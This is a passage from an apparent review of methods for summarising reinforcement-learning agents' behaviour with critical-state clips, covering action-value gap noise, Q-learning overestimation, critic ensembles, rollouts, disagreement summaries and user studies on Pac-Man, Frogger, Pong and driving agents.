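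| Measure | Four equal actions | Nine equal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | 2.06*s* | 2.97*s* |
| Best-mean gap | 1.03*s* | 1.49*s* |
| Best-second gap | 0.73*s* | 0.55*s* |

The best-worst gap grows with the number of actions because the highest and lowest draws move further apart. The best-second gap shrinks because the two highest draws move closer together. Going from four actions to nine therefore makes the best-worst gap noisier, even if the agent has tried every action equally often. This may be a second reason why the best-worst gap worked in the simpler Pac-Man and not in the Atari game.

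Estimation error adds 2.97*s* to a harmless state's score on average, but the amount varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.81*s* for nine actions. This variation can change the ranking, and a summary includes only the highest-scoring states. Among 10,000 harmless states with independent errors, the five highest gaps will typically all be above 6*s*. A state in which one of the nine actions really is 3*s* worse than the others has an estimated gap of about 4.5*s* on average, and roughly 400 of the 10,000 harmless states score higher than that.

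Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, call a similar effect the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. In a policy summary, the gaps of the selected clips are therefore exaggerated on average, even if the estimates are right on average over all states. Recording more games gives the algorithm more states that are truly critical to choose from, but also more states with large errors.

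The calculation is a simplification because a network makes similar errors in neighbouring frames. This leaves fewer independent chances for a large error, but one such error can move a whole class of harmless states to the top of the ranking.

Errors are also larger in some states than in others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted curves to the true values of ten equally good actions at a few sampled states. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart, and a more flexible curve that matched every sample exactly was less accurate between them. If a car has seldom driven in fog, *s* might be 1 on ordinary roads and 5 in fog. With nine actions, harmless states would then have an average gap of about 3 on ordinary roads and 15 in fog. A summary would tend to include foggy states whether or not the choice of action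 matters there.

### Good predictions of the return, poor gaps

Researchers usually judge a value network (critic) by how well it predicts returns, which is a poor measure of how accurately it estimates the gaps between actions. Suppose returns vary across states with a standard deviation of 20, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 5. The network then accounts for about 94% of the variation in returns, but in a state with nine equally good actions, its errors alone produce an average gap of about 15 between the highest and lowest estimates.

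Moghaddasi measured this problem in a simulated wildfire. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) each choose among 20 actions at every step, and a critic learns to predict the whole team's return. An action's "credit" is its value minus the policy-weighted average value of the agent's actions, so, like the action-value gap, it is a difference between values. To check the credits, Moghaddasi returned to saved moments, tried each of one agent's 20 actions, and simulated the rest of the fire 16 times per action.

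The four critics accounted for 91% to 95% of the variation in returns, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times too large. Noise in the replays inflates the measured credit, so the factor rose to between 20 and 42 with 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fire. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases Moghaddasi examined for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, yet the critics still assigned credit. They also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics. A summary built on such values would consist largely of errors, though these results come from one simulator and one type of critic.

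Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. They studied a language-model agent that does household tasks in a text game. The only reward is 1 for completing the task, so a value is a probability of success. For 195 pairs of actions that the agent was considering in the same state, they tried each action and let the agent continue three times to see how often it succeeded. The critic, which estimates these values, ranked 57% of the pairs correctly. It ranked 53% correctly among pairs in the lower half of its estimated gaps, which is close to guessing, and 71% among pairs in the top quarter.

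Large estimated gaps are therefore more reliable than small ones, which helps a method that uses only the largest. Even so, 29% of the pairs in the top quarter were in the wrong order. The test also included only actions that the policy had proposed, so it doesn't cover the neglected actions that caused problems in Atari Pac-Man.

A critic used for summaries must be tested on how well it compares actions within one state. *Mulligan* (2026), a project on robots that learn from their own attempts, notes that a critic can recognise successful attempts and still fail to choose better actions. A critic may score well on a test that pools many states by telling easy states from hard ones. This does not help it estimate the gap, because the value shared by all actions in a state cancels when one action's value is subtracted from another's.

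### Overestimation

Q-learning, the method behind many game-playing agents, adds an error of its own. After each step it moves the value of the action towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \hat{Q}(S_{t+1}, a)$$

Taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if all actions have the same true value and the estimation errors average to zero across actions but are not all zero, the highest estimate is always too high, whatever the source of the errors. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the average excess is ε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) for *m* actions, or 0.6ε with four and 0.8ε with nine. The next update uses the inflated value in its target, which spreads the error to earlier states.

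If the excess were the same everywhere, it would not change the agent's preferences, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice it differs between states and actions. For example, an action that ends the episode has no next state, so the formula for its target contains no maximum and adds no excess. Suppose the car's network overrates by 10 every next state reached without a collision. Behind the braking car, the value of braking rises from 1.71 to 10.71, while the value of speeding up stays at −100 because it ends the drive, so the gap grows from 101.71 to 110.71. On the open road, all three actions gain the same amount and the gap stays at 1.

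In Pac-Man, the same effect enlarges the gap whenever a ghost could catch the player, because being caught loses the value of the rest of the game, which is overestimated. A summary will then show more ghost encounters and fewer chances to eat a power pill than it would with correct values. This happens to favour dangerous states, but it also adds to the repetition that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV tries to limit.

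Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the deep Q-network (DQN), then the standard Atari agent, consistently overestimated action values in the six games they show, sometimes vastly. Their remedy, Double DQN, has one network choose the best next action and an older copy of that network evaluate it. Because the copy resembles the original, their errors are still related. Nagarajan, White and Machado tested 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one. Training two separate sets of values, each used to evaluate the other's choices, reduced the overestimation in 42 games.

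Value estimates can also be too low, as they often were when the two sets of values had separate networks. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that critics underestimate values when the network that chooses the actions is small. All these measurements concern the level of the values, and a lower level doesn't guarantee more accurate gaps between actions. Subtracting the same excess from every action's value doesn't change the summary.

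### An agent that doesn't see what matters

Noise puts harmless states into a summary, where a viewer may notice that nothing is at stake. An ignorant agent causes the opposite error. If a car has never skidded, its network may give braking and gentle steering the same value on ice, so the gap is near 0 and the icy road never appears. The viewer sees five sensible clips and has no way of telling that something is missing. (Unlike in a dead end that the agent's policy creates, the true gap here can be large.)

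Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents might not recognise states that people would consider important, because HIGHLIGHTS relies on each agent's own judgement. They trained three Pac-Man agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and people clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries to simpler ones only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the other two agents' summaries may have been less useful because their Q-values were less accurate, or because weaker agents have fewer skills to show. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

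Karino and colleagues saved the value network of their simulated walker at regular intervals during training, found the ten most critical states according to each version, and compared them with the ten from the final version. In some agents, but not all, the return rose sharply soon after the two lists began to match, as if the agent had learned to walk. Before that point, ranking states by such an agent's scores would have selected different ones. The comparison measured only the smallest distance between the two lists, so a single similar state was enough for a match.

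Wrong value estimates matter most for people deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, who also have the greatest need for a summary. A poor agent's summary can look reassuring because the agent hasn't learned which situations are critical. A good score doesn't entirely remove this concern, since Grushin and colleagues' nearly perfect Pong agent also underrated some important moments.

### Several critics instead of one

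Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. How much this helps depends on which quantity one averages. Suppose five critics have independent errors, each with standard deviation *s*, and a state has nine actions.

| Score | Average in a harmless state | Spread among harmless states | Average if one action is worse by 3*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from one critic | 2.97*s* | 0.81*s* | 4.47*s* |
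| Average of five critics' gaps | 2.97*s* | 0.36*s* | 4.47*s* |
| Gap between five critics' averaged values | 1.33*s* | 0.36*s* | 3.64*s* |

Averaging the gaps makes extreme gaps that arise by chance less common, but it does not remove the false gap in each critic's estimates. Averaging the values before taking the highest and lowest lets the errors cancel, and the critical state then stands 2.3*s* above the harmless ones instead of 1.5*s*. This works only if all the critics estimate the values of the same policy in the same units. Different agents follow different policies, so Amir and Amir's proposal would require averaging gaps or ranks instead.

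Adding critics helps less than the table implies if they make the same mistakes. In Nagarajan, White and Machado's experiments, two sets of values that shared most of a network overestimated more than two that didn't, and training the two sets on separate data reduced the error further. Complete separation also made the agents play somewhat worse, but this doesn't matter for critics used only to score clips. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) notes that averaging any finite number of Q-functions still leaves a positive bias.

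Disagreement between critics is a useful warning that their value estimates may be wrong. *CARE-VI* (2026) ranks actions by the average of two critics' estimates minus the difference between them, so that uncertain actions look worse. This suits an agent choosing an action, but it can create false gaps in a summary. If two actions both average 10, and the critics agree about one but differ by 8 about the other, the adjusted values are 10 and 2. A summary method should instead average the critics' estimates of the gap and subtract the difference between those estimates. A gap that two critics put at 12 and 2 would score 7 − 10 = −3, and one that they put at 6 and 5 would score 5.5 − 1 = 4.5.

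No number of critics will reveal a danger that none of them has met, unless they happen to disagree about it.

### An outside critic

A stronger agent's action values can help identify critical states that a weak agent misses. For example, an experienced driver's values would show a large gap on ice. Torrey and Taylor's teacher similarly used the gaps in its own values to choose when to give advice. However, the stronger agent's values assume that it takes over after the first action, so the gap is small where it could easily recover from a mistake, even if the weak agent would crash.

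A critic trained to evaluate the weak agent's own policy avoids this, but it needs data on actions that the policy seldom takes. *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) found that an agent can complete its task even when its Q-values are inaccurate away from its usual path. Alternating between random exploration and the agent's own policy during training produced fairly accurate Q-values. For a summary, one could let the agent play, insert an occasional random action, and train the critic on what follows.

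The training method also affects how well a critic ranks actions. *RankQ* (2026) tested how often robot critics rated a successful action above a worse one. The critic that learned only from differences between successive value estimates, which is how most agents learn their Q-values, was the least accurate and improved most slowly. A critic that also learned an explicit ordering of actions did best. *Mulligan* shows why such critics need testing on data they have not seen. Between 125,000 and 150,000 training updates, one critic's score for separating successes from failures became perfect on its training data but fell from 0.94 to 0.90 and from 0.91 to 0.86 on two sets of unseen attempts (0.5 is chance).

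### Simulated rollouts

The most direct remedy is to measure the return of each action in a simulator, as one can for agents without Q-values. This doesn't depend on value estimates, so it can reveal the danger of an icy road that the agent's network rates as harmless. If the simulator can't restart from a saved moment, Grushin and colleagues point out that replaying the same actions from the beginning reaches it again, as long as the environment is deterministic. A rollout can stop before the episode ends because discounting shrinks later rewards. By their estimate, stopping after 299 steps at γ = 0.99 leaves out about 5% of the effect.

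Rollout estimates are also noisy. If the return after the same action varies with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 2, and nine equally good actions will show a gap of about 6. Using the same random events for every action removes much of this noise. When Moghaddasi gave the two replays of a step independent random events instead of shared ones, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger. But even with shared events, 256 replays per action were too few to rank one agent's actions reliably, because most of the true differences were tiny.

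Measuring the gap in all 10,000 states, with 100 rollouts for each of nine actions, would take 9 million rollouts. Measuring only the 50 states with the largest estimated gaps takes 45,000, and the summary can then show the five with the largest measured gaps. The new measurements also help filter out states that made the list because the network overestimated their gaps, since that error doesn't increase the gap measured in the simulator. Double Q-learning similarly selects an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another.

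The shortlist still omits every dangerous state that the network scores low. Grushin and colleagues drew half of their test moments at random, partly to catch such cases, and a summary could also include randomly chosen states. If 100 of 10,000 states are critical ones that the network missed, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

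## Do people judge agents better after seeing such summaries?

A simulator can measure how much reward an agent would lose by making a mistake in a state, but only an experiment with people can show whether they learn more about the agent from states where mistakes lose a lot of reward than from ordinary ones. In most of these experiments, participants watch summaries of two agents and choose the one they would like to play on their behalf. The researchers know each agent's average score, so they can mark each choice as right or wrong.

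### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested this in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The 200-game and 400-game agents were the hardest pair to tell apart, because the better one scored only 21% more. The 2,000-game agent scored 40% more than the 400-game agent and 69% more than the 200-game agent.

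Participants read the rules and had to pass a quiz. With the game score hidden, they then compared all three pairs under each of three summary methods, for a total of nine choices. Each correct choice added 10 cents to a base payment of $1.50. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained each choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS and from two simpler methods. One method showed the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out. The other picked clips at random from the recording. The second experiment had 48 new participants and replaced the first-clips method with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

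Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a correct choice divided by the chance of a wrong one. For example, if people are right 70% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 means they are right about 85% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 | All three |
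| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 games |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 2 | 4.2 (hardest pair only) | 200 and 400 games |

Clips from the start of the game misled people most about the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. Participants often called the 2,000-game agent risky, and one expected its game to end before the weaker agent's because of its turns. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game. Someone who watches only the opening can't see that those risks turn out well.

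Random clips were a stronger baseline. Amir and Amir suggest that in the first experiment the 200-game and 2,000-game agents differed so much that people could identify the better one even from random clips, while the 200-game and 400-game agents were hard to tell apart with any summary. When they pooled both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs of agents.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's advantage on the hardest pair seems to come from a few clips. Participants often mentioned that the 200-game agent's summary showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the 400-game agent ate ghosts. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries did worse on this pair than in the first experiment, which makes the advantage look larger, but it remained significant after Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data.

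The experiments tested many people but few summaries. Participants could see different random clips, but they seem to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and there was only one agent at each level of training. Adding participants doesn't average out luck in which clips were selected. The clips HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects depend on the order in which states arrive, so a different set of 50 games might have produced a summary in which the 200-game agent never gets caught.

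### Describing what an agent is trying to do

People can pick the better player without knowing what either agent is trying to do. Huber and colleagues therefore gave 134 people a second task as well. Their three Atari Pac-Man agents were the standard one, the one that learned only from power pills and the one with an extra penalty for being caught. Participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six, such as power pills, ghosts and cherries. The researchers had fixed the scoring in advance. For the power-pill agent, selecting power pills or Pac-Man earned a point and any other object lost one. (Pac-Man counted because the agents relied mainly on the area around him.)

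Huber and colleagues assigned 33 or 34 people to each of four groups. Two groups saw random clips and two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, which marked in green the parts of the picture that contributed most to the network's output.

| Measure | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
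| Correct choices of the better agent | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Score for selecting objects, all agents | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction in the strategy task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |

With random clips, people chose the better agent little more often than the 50% expected from guessing (95% confidence interval 45% to 64%). HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised the share of correct choices to 70% (p = 0.014). When both groups also had saliency maps, the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.18).

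The clips made a larger difference to the strategy task (p = 0.008 without maps, p = 0.00003 with them). People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to name the agent's specific goal, probably because random clips mostly show Pac-Man eating ordinary dots, which every agent does, while a clip of a decision about a power pill shows whether the agent goes out of its way to get one.

Saliency maps didn't significantly improve any of the main results. They may have helped people write better descriptions of the agents after HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (the score rose from 1.50 to 2.13, p = 0.088) and choose between agents after random clips (p = 0.062). But with random clips, the object score was lower with maps than without. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so the maps are more likely to have hurt the object score than helped it.

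Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely scattered colouring as a sign of a thorough agent, but the agent hadn't yet learned which information was important. The maps also differed little between actions, so they could not show why the agent chose one action over another.

### When two agents have the same highlights

Two agents that have learned a game well are likely to rank the same states as most important and take the same actions in them. Their summaries can then look nearly identical even if the agents behave differently in many other states. If the summaries show different situations, viewers can't see what each agent would have done in the other's situations.

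In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) instead select states where the two agents choose different actions. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays. At each state, the program asks the other agent which action it would take.
2. If the actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps (5 in the game Frogger, 10 in a driving task) while the program records where it ends up.
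3. The program returns the simulator to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

The program then ranks the disagreements by how far apart they lead the agents. Let $s_L$ and $s_D$ be the states that the leader and the other agent reach after the same number of steps:

$$I = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

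Here V(s) is the sum of both agents' values for the state, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to between 0 and 1. If the two agents value the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other agent's final state at 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the score is 0. Comparing Q-values at the moment of disagreement could make this disagreement look important, because each agent's Q-value for the other's action may be too low.

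Amitai and Amir tested the method in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that perceived oncoming cars less well averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Each of 74 participants compared all three pairs of agents, using either HIGHLIGHTS summaries or disagreement summaries.

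People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries often failed to identify the better agent, even though the expert scored about twice as much as the others. Many thought the expert was indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreement summaries did significantly better on all three pairs (p < 0.0001 for the two pairs that included the expert and p = 0.018 for the other). It is uncertain which agent in that last pair is better, since their average scores of 55,000 and 50,000 come from only ten games each.

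The disagreement clips showed different states from the HIGHLIGHTS videos, and they also put both agents on the same screen, while HIGHLIGHTS participants watched one video per agent. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the agents side by side. An experiment could test this by showing both agents together in states that HIGHLIGHTS selects.

In a second experiment, 45 people watched simulated drivers with different reward functions and said which of two drivers showed a given trait more strongly. Everyone saw both kinds of summary. The disagreement summaries did significantly better for only one of the two pairs of drivers (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. That driver was trained to keep its distance from other cars, but the summary made it look like the other driver, which was rewarded for driving in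 that lane.

Disagreement summaries are suited to choosing between two agents, but they never show a mistake that both agents make. For example, if two driving agents both fail to brake on ice, the summary won't include that moment. Someone deciding whether either agent is safe enough needs a separate summary of each one. The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

### Reward charts and written summaries

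Septon and colleagues compared clips of agents against reward decomposition, which shows how much an agent expects to gain from each part of the reward. They trained agents with a separate Q-value for each part, such as speeding up or changing lanes, and drew these values as bars. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. After screening, 127 people took part in a highway task and 159 in Atari Pac-Man.

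Each task had four groups. Two watched videos, one of states chosen by importance and the other of states sampled at random from the recording. The other two saw the same states with reward charts, shown as still pictures because people need time to read the bars. The importance score was the gap between the best and worst action values on the highway, where the car has five actions, and between the best and second-best in Pac-Man.

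The charts improved people's answers in both tasks. Clips chosen by importance beat randomly sampled clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but the difference on the highway was not significant. When people had the charts, the choice of states made no significant difference overall.

Choosing states by importance may still have helped people judge close preferences. One driver received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary dots. The table shows how often people identified the stronger preference.

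| What participants saw | Driver: speeding up over changing lanes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over dots |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| Importance clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with charts | 44% | 20% |
| Importance states with charts | 55% | 31% |

The question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Compared with guessing, none of the groups did well on the Pac-Man agent, and both groups without charts did worse on the driver. The groups were small and their confidence intervals mostly overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that importance helps.

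Admoni and colleagues compared their language model's summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The study had 192 participants after exclusions and used three agents from the key-and-door task. One agent could see everything in front of it, another saw only a 3 × 3 area, and the third acted at random. Participants received either a written summary or a set of clips, then watched three videos of about 20 seconds and picked the one that showed the same agent. They did this once for each agent.

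Text and clip summaries both led to more correct matches than guessing, and the difference between them was not significant for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). With about 96 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because one of the three agents had no strategy.

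Six graduate students, acting as experts, wrote their own summaries from videos before checking the language model's summaries, which included about 81% of their points. But the model's summaries also contained errors that a viewer can't easily detect. One said that an agent frequently checked for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed it agreed.

### Confidence and preference are poor guides

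People's confidence often didn't match their accuracy. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, but people were no more confident. People were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair of agents, where they were also more accurate, and on the easiest pair, where they were not. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

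Later studies also found that people's accuracy did not always improve together with their confidence or satisfaction. Disagreement summaries made people much more accurate at comparing Frogger agents, but not significantly more confident or satisfied. Septon and colleagues' reward charts improved accuracy compared with videos, but not confidence or satisfaction. In Admoni and colleagues' study, readers of the written summary were significantly more confident about identifying the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

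In a separate task, however, 75.5% of participants preferred the written summary after watching two minutes of an agent's play and seeing both the written and video summaries. Admoni and colleagues repeat this figure in *From Actions to Words*, the 2026 version of the paper. Participants said that the text explained the agent's behaviour, while the videos left them to interpret it themselves. One believed that the text revealed the agent's code. The language model had been given only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave for the agent's behaviour were guesses.

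To find out whether a summary works, researchers therefore need tasks with right answers as well as ratings. Confidence also matters, because someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may rely on it when they should not.

### What a correct choice shows about understanding

Choosing the better of two agents is a limited test, since a guess is right half the time. People can also choose correctly for reasons that have little to do with the agent's decisions. Amir and Amir hid the score, but some participants noted that one agent had cleared more of the board, which reveals much of the same information. Another participant preferred an agent because it "went the way I would have". These viewers may have picked the better player without being able to say when it would fail.

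The choice is also relative, so people can correctly pick the better of two agents without realizing that neither is good enough to use. It measures only which agent they trust more, although Huber and colleagues treat it as a measure of calibrated trust. In their trust studies, by contrast, Huang and colleagues asked when people would rely on an agent.

A more demanding test is to have people predict what an agent will do. Lage and colleagues showed participants a summary and had them select the agent's actions in states outside it, in a grid world and in a simulator of HIV treatment. They used summaries designed to let an observer reconstruct the policy, not clips chosen by importance. Importance clips might do worse on this test, because an agent's behaviour next to a ghost reveals little about which corridor it prefers when no ghost is near. Amir and Amir suggest testing both prediction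 and how well people work with an agent on a shared task.

Which agent is better also depends on what "better" means. The Pac-Man experiments used the average game score, which suited a game with fixed rules. For self-driving cars, Amitai and Amir note that some people would accept a little more risk for a faster journey, so there may be no single best agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) avoided this problem by giving participants the scoring rule, so they could judge each policy by the same standard as the researchers. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged its updated policies. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

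### How far the Pac-Man results carry

Almost all the evidence that selecting states by importance works better than selecting them at random comes from Pac-Man. Importance did better there both for agents with four actions and hand-designed features and for agents with nine actions that learned from pixels. Septon and colleagues found no such advantage in a highway driving task. The importance formula probably doesn't explain the difference, because they used the same gap between the best and worst action values as the first Pac-Man study. The main Frogger and grid-world experiments had no group that saw random clips, so they don't test whether importance is better than random selection. However, Amitai and Amir report an earlier test in which HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare Frogger agents of very different skill.

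Several features of Pac-Man probably help viewers judge its agents. Anyone who knows the rules can see at once that being caught is bad and that eating a blue ghost is good. The whole maze is on the screen, and a better agent does things that a weak one can't, such as luring ghosts towards a power pill before eating it. Most of Huber and colleagues' participants had also played the game before, even if it was more than five years earlier. Septon and colleagues suggest that agents have less room to behave distinctively on the highway. If every agent just drives along and occasionally changes lanes, a clip of an important moment may look much like any other.

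How useful a summary is also depends on the task. HIGHLIGHTS clips are useful for comparing agents that handle high-stakes moments differently, such as Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, but less useful when agents differ in ordinary driving style, because the importance score doesn't measure style.

The participants in these comparisons were mostly crowdworkers who watched simulated agents for a few dollars and risked at most a small bonus. A doctor reviewing a treatment policy has expert knowledge and much more at stake. The doctor might learn more than a layperson from a few critical cases, or might distrust a summary that leaves out the routine ones. Huber and colleagues want to test whether their results hold in healthcare.

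## Do critical states help people decide when to trust an agent?

Someone who can pick the better of two agents still doesn't know whether to rely on it. Huang and colleagues wanted summaries to also help people decide whether to use an agent at all, and when to take control from it while it runs. People make both decisions badly when they trust the agent too much or too little. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car might keep taking the wheel in situations the car can handle, or fail to take it when the car needs help.

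### Comparing two sets of critical states

Huang and colleagues' argument depends on comparing the states an agent treats as critical with those that a person who knows the task considers critical. The entropy test or the best-mean gap can find the agent's states, but a program can't make the comparison because nobody has written down the person's states, which may differ from one person to the next. Huang and colleagues therefore show people the agent's critical states, with the action it takes in each, and let them look for discrepancies.

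A critical state may be missing, for example if a car hasn't learned that stopping at a red light matters. A state may be spurious, for example if a car treats slowing down as critical despite plenty of room ahead. Or the agent may treat the right state as critical but take the wrong action there. Any of these suggests that the agent has failed to learn something basic about the task, which is a reason not to use it.

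Suppose a car's critical states are stopping at a red light, stopping for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and stopping at an empty crosswalk. One passenger sees that stopping at the empty crosswalk is wrong and refuses to ride. Another accepts the car but notices that every pedestrian in the summary is on a crosswalk, so they will be ready to take control if somebody crosses the road elsewhere.

*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis by the same first author, explains why a few states could be enough. A large neural network can behave in any way in states the viewer hasn't seen, so showing its whole policy would take an example from every state. But if the policy acts almost at random wherever little is at stake, a viewer who knows its critical states can infer how it acts elsewhere. In one small grid, an agent can move only up or right and earns 10 at one goal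 and 1 at another. Its only critical state is the square where moving right makes the better goal unreachable.

### Taking control while the agent runs

After choosing to use the agent, a person must decide from moment to moment whether to step in. Huang and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Does the person consider the state critical? | Does the agent treat it as critical? | What the person should do |
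|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the agent alone, since any action will do |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the agent alone, since it acted correctly in the summary |
| Yes | No | Take control immediately |

Without a summary, a person can't tell the last two rows apart. In both, a lot is at stake and the person doesn't know whether the agent has learned what to do. The table is for a person who saw no wrong actions in the summary. Someone who saw one and used the agent anyway should also take control in states like the one where it happened.

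An agent may act correctly in a state that it doesn't treat as critical. For example, if its policy chooses evenly between braking, holding speed and speeding up behind a braking car, it brakes a third of the time. A person would still be right to take control, because a one in three chance of avoiding a collision isn't good enough.

### One planted error in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of discrepancy. They chose Pong because its critical states are easy to recognise, since the ball is close to the player's paddle and the paddle has to move at once. They constructed the sets of critical states by hand instead of using a trained agent, so that each set had at most one error. Of the five sets, one was correct, one had a missing state, one had a spurious state, one had a mildly spurious state, and one had a wrong action. A sixth group of participants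 saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games.

The 72 participants, an average of 12 per group, first judged six game positions and agreed that two were critical. They then saw their set and said whether they would take control in each of the six positions. They also rated how much they trusted the agent, whether they would deploy it, and whether it needed their help.

Seeing the wrong action sharply lowered all three ratings compared with seeing the correct set (p < 0.0001). It also made people more likely to take control in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in a weakly critical position (p < 0.01), so their distrust spread beyond the kind of state where they had seen the error.

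Missing and spurious states did not significantly lower the ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). In the set with a missing state, the policy had apparently not learned to move up for a ball coming from above, but it handled the other critical situation correctly. People should therefore have taken control in only one of the two positions, but the trend appeared in both. They may have become slightly more cautious in general without working out where the agent would fail.

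Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. With about 12 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. But the participants had marked both critical positions themselves shortly before seeing the set, which should have made the gap easier to notice than it would be in practice.

Almost half the people who saw the correct set said they would take control in a critical position, although they had just seen the agent act correctly in a similar one. Taking control would have been unnecessary, because this is the case in the table's second row, where people should leave the agent alone. People who knew only the win rate said they would take control somewhat more often.

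The kind of wrong action and what follows it may also affect trust. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects and chose whether to bet on the robot or on a coin lottery, with $2 of their pay at stake. Slips and lapses, which in the usual classification of human error are badly executed or forgotten steps, greatly reduced the robot's perceived reliability. Mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong, reduced it least. After any kind of failure, people saw the robot as reliable again if it eventually succeeded, so a summary that ends with successes might undo the effect of an earlier failure.

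### Two driving policies

The second study used real trained agents in a top-down highway simulator. One policy trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average, while the other trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Many crashes were unavoidable because the agent could only steer and the cars around it were slower. The crash rates differ by only about 9%, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled.

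Each of the 60 participants saw both policies either as ten critical states chosen by clustering, as randomly selected states, or as a one-minute recording of the agent driving. At least two of the worse policy's critical states were spurious, and its critical states showed simpler traffic on average. All the better policy's critical states looked reasonable. People then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

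People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while people who had seen the recording or random states were not. This is the strongest evidence that critical states improve decisions about relying on an agent.

The trust ratings were less clear. People who had seen critical states tended to favour the better policy on every question, but the interaction between summary type and policy quality was weak (p = 0.1), and the follow-up comparisons were not significant. They did agree more with the better policy's critical states (p = 0.01), so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the worse policy's.

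People who saw critical states were also less likely to take control from either policy than people who saw the recording or random states. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. It is a gain if the other groups were too cautious, but the worse policy fails in some of the seven situations, and a person should take control in those. The analysis combined all seven situations, so it can't establish whether people took control where the policy fails and held back elsewhere.

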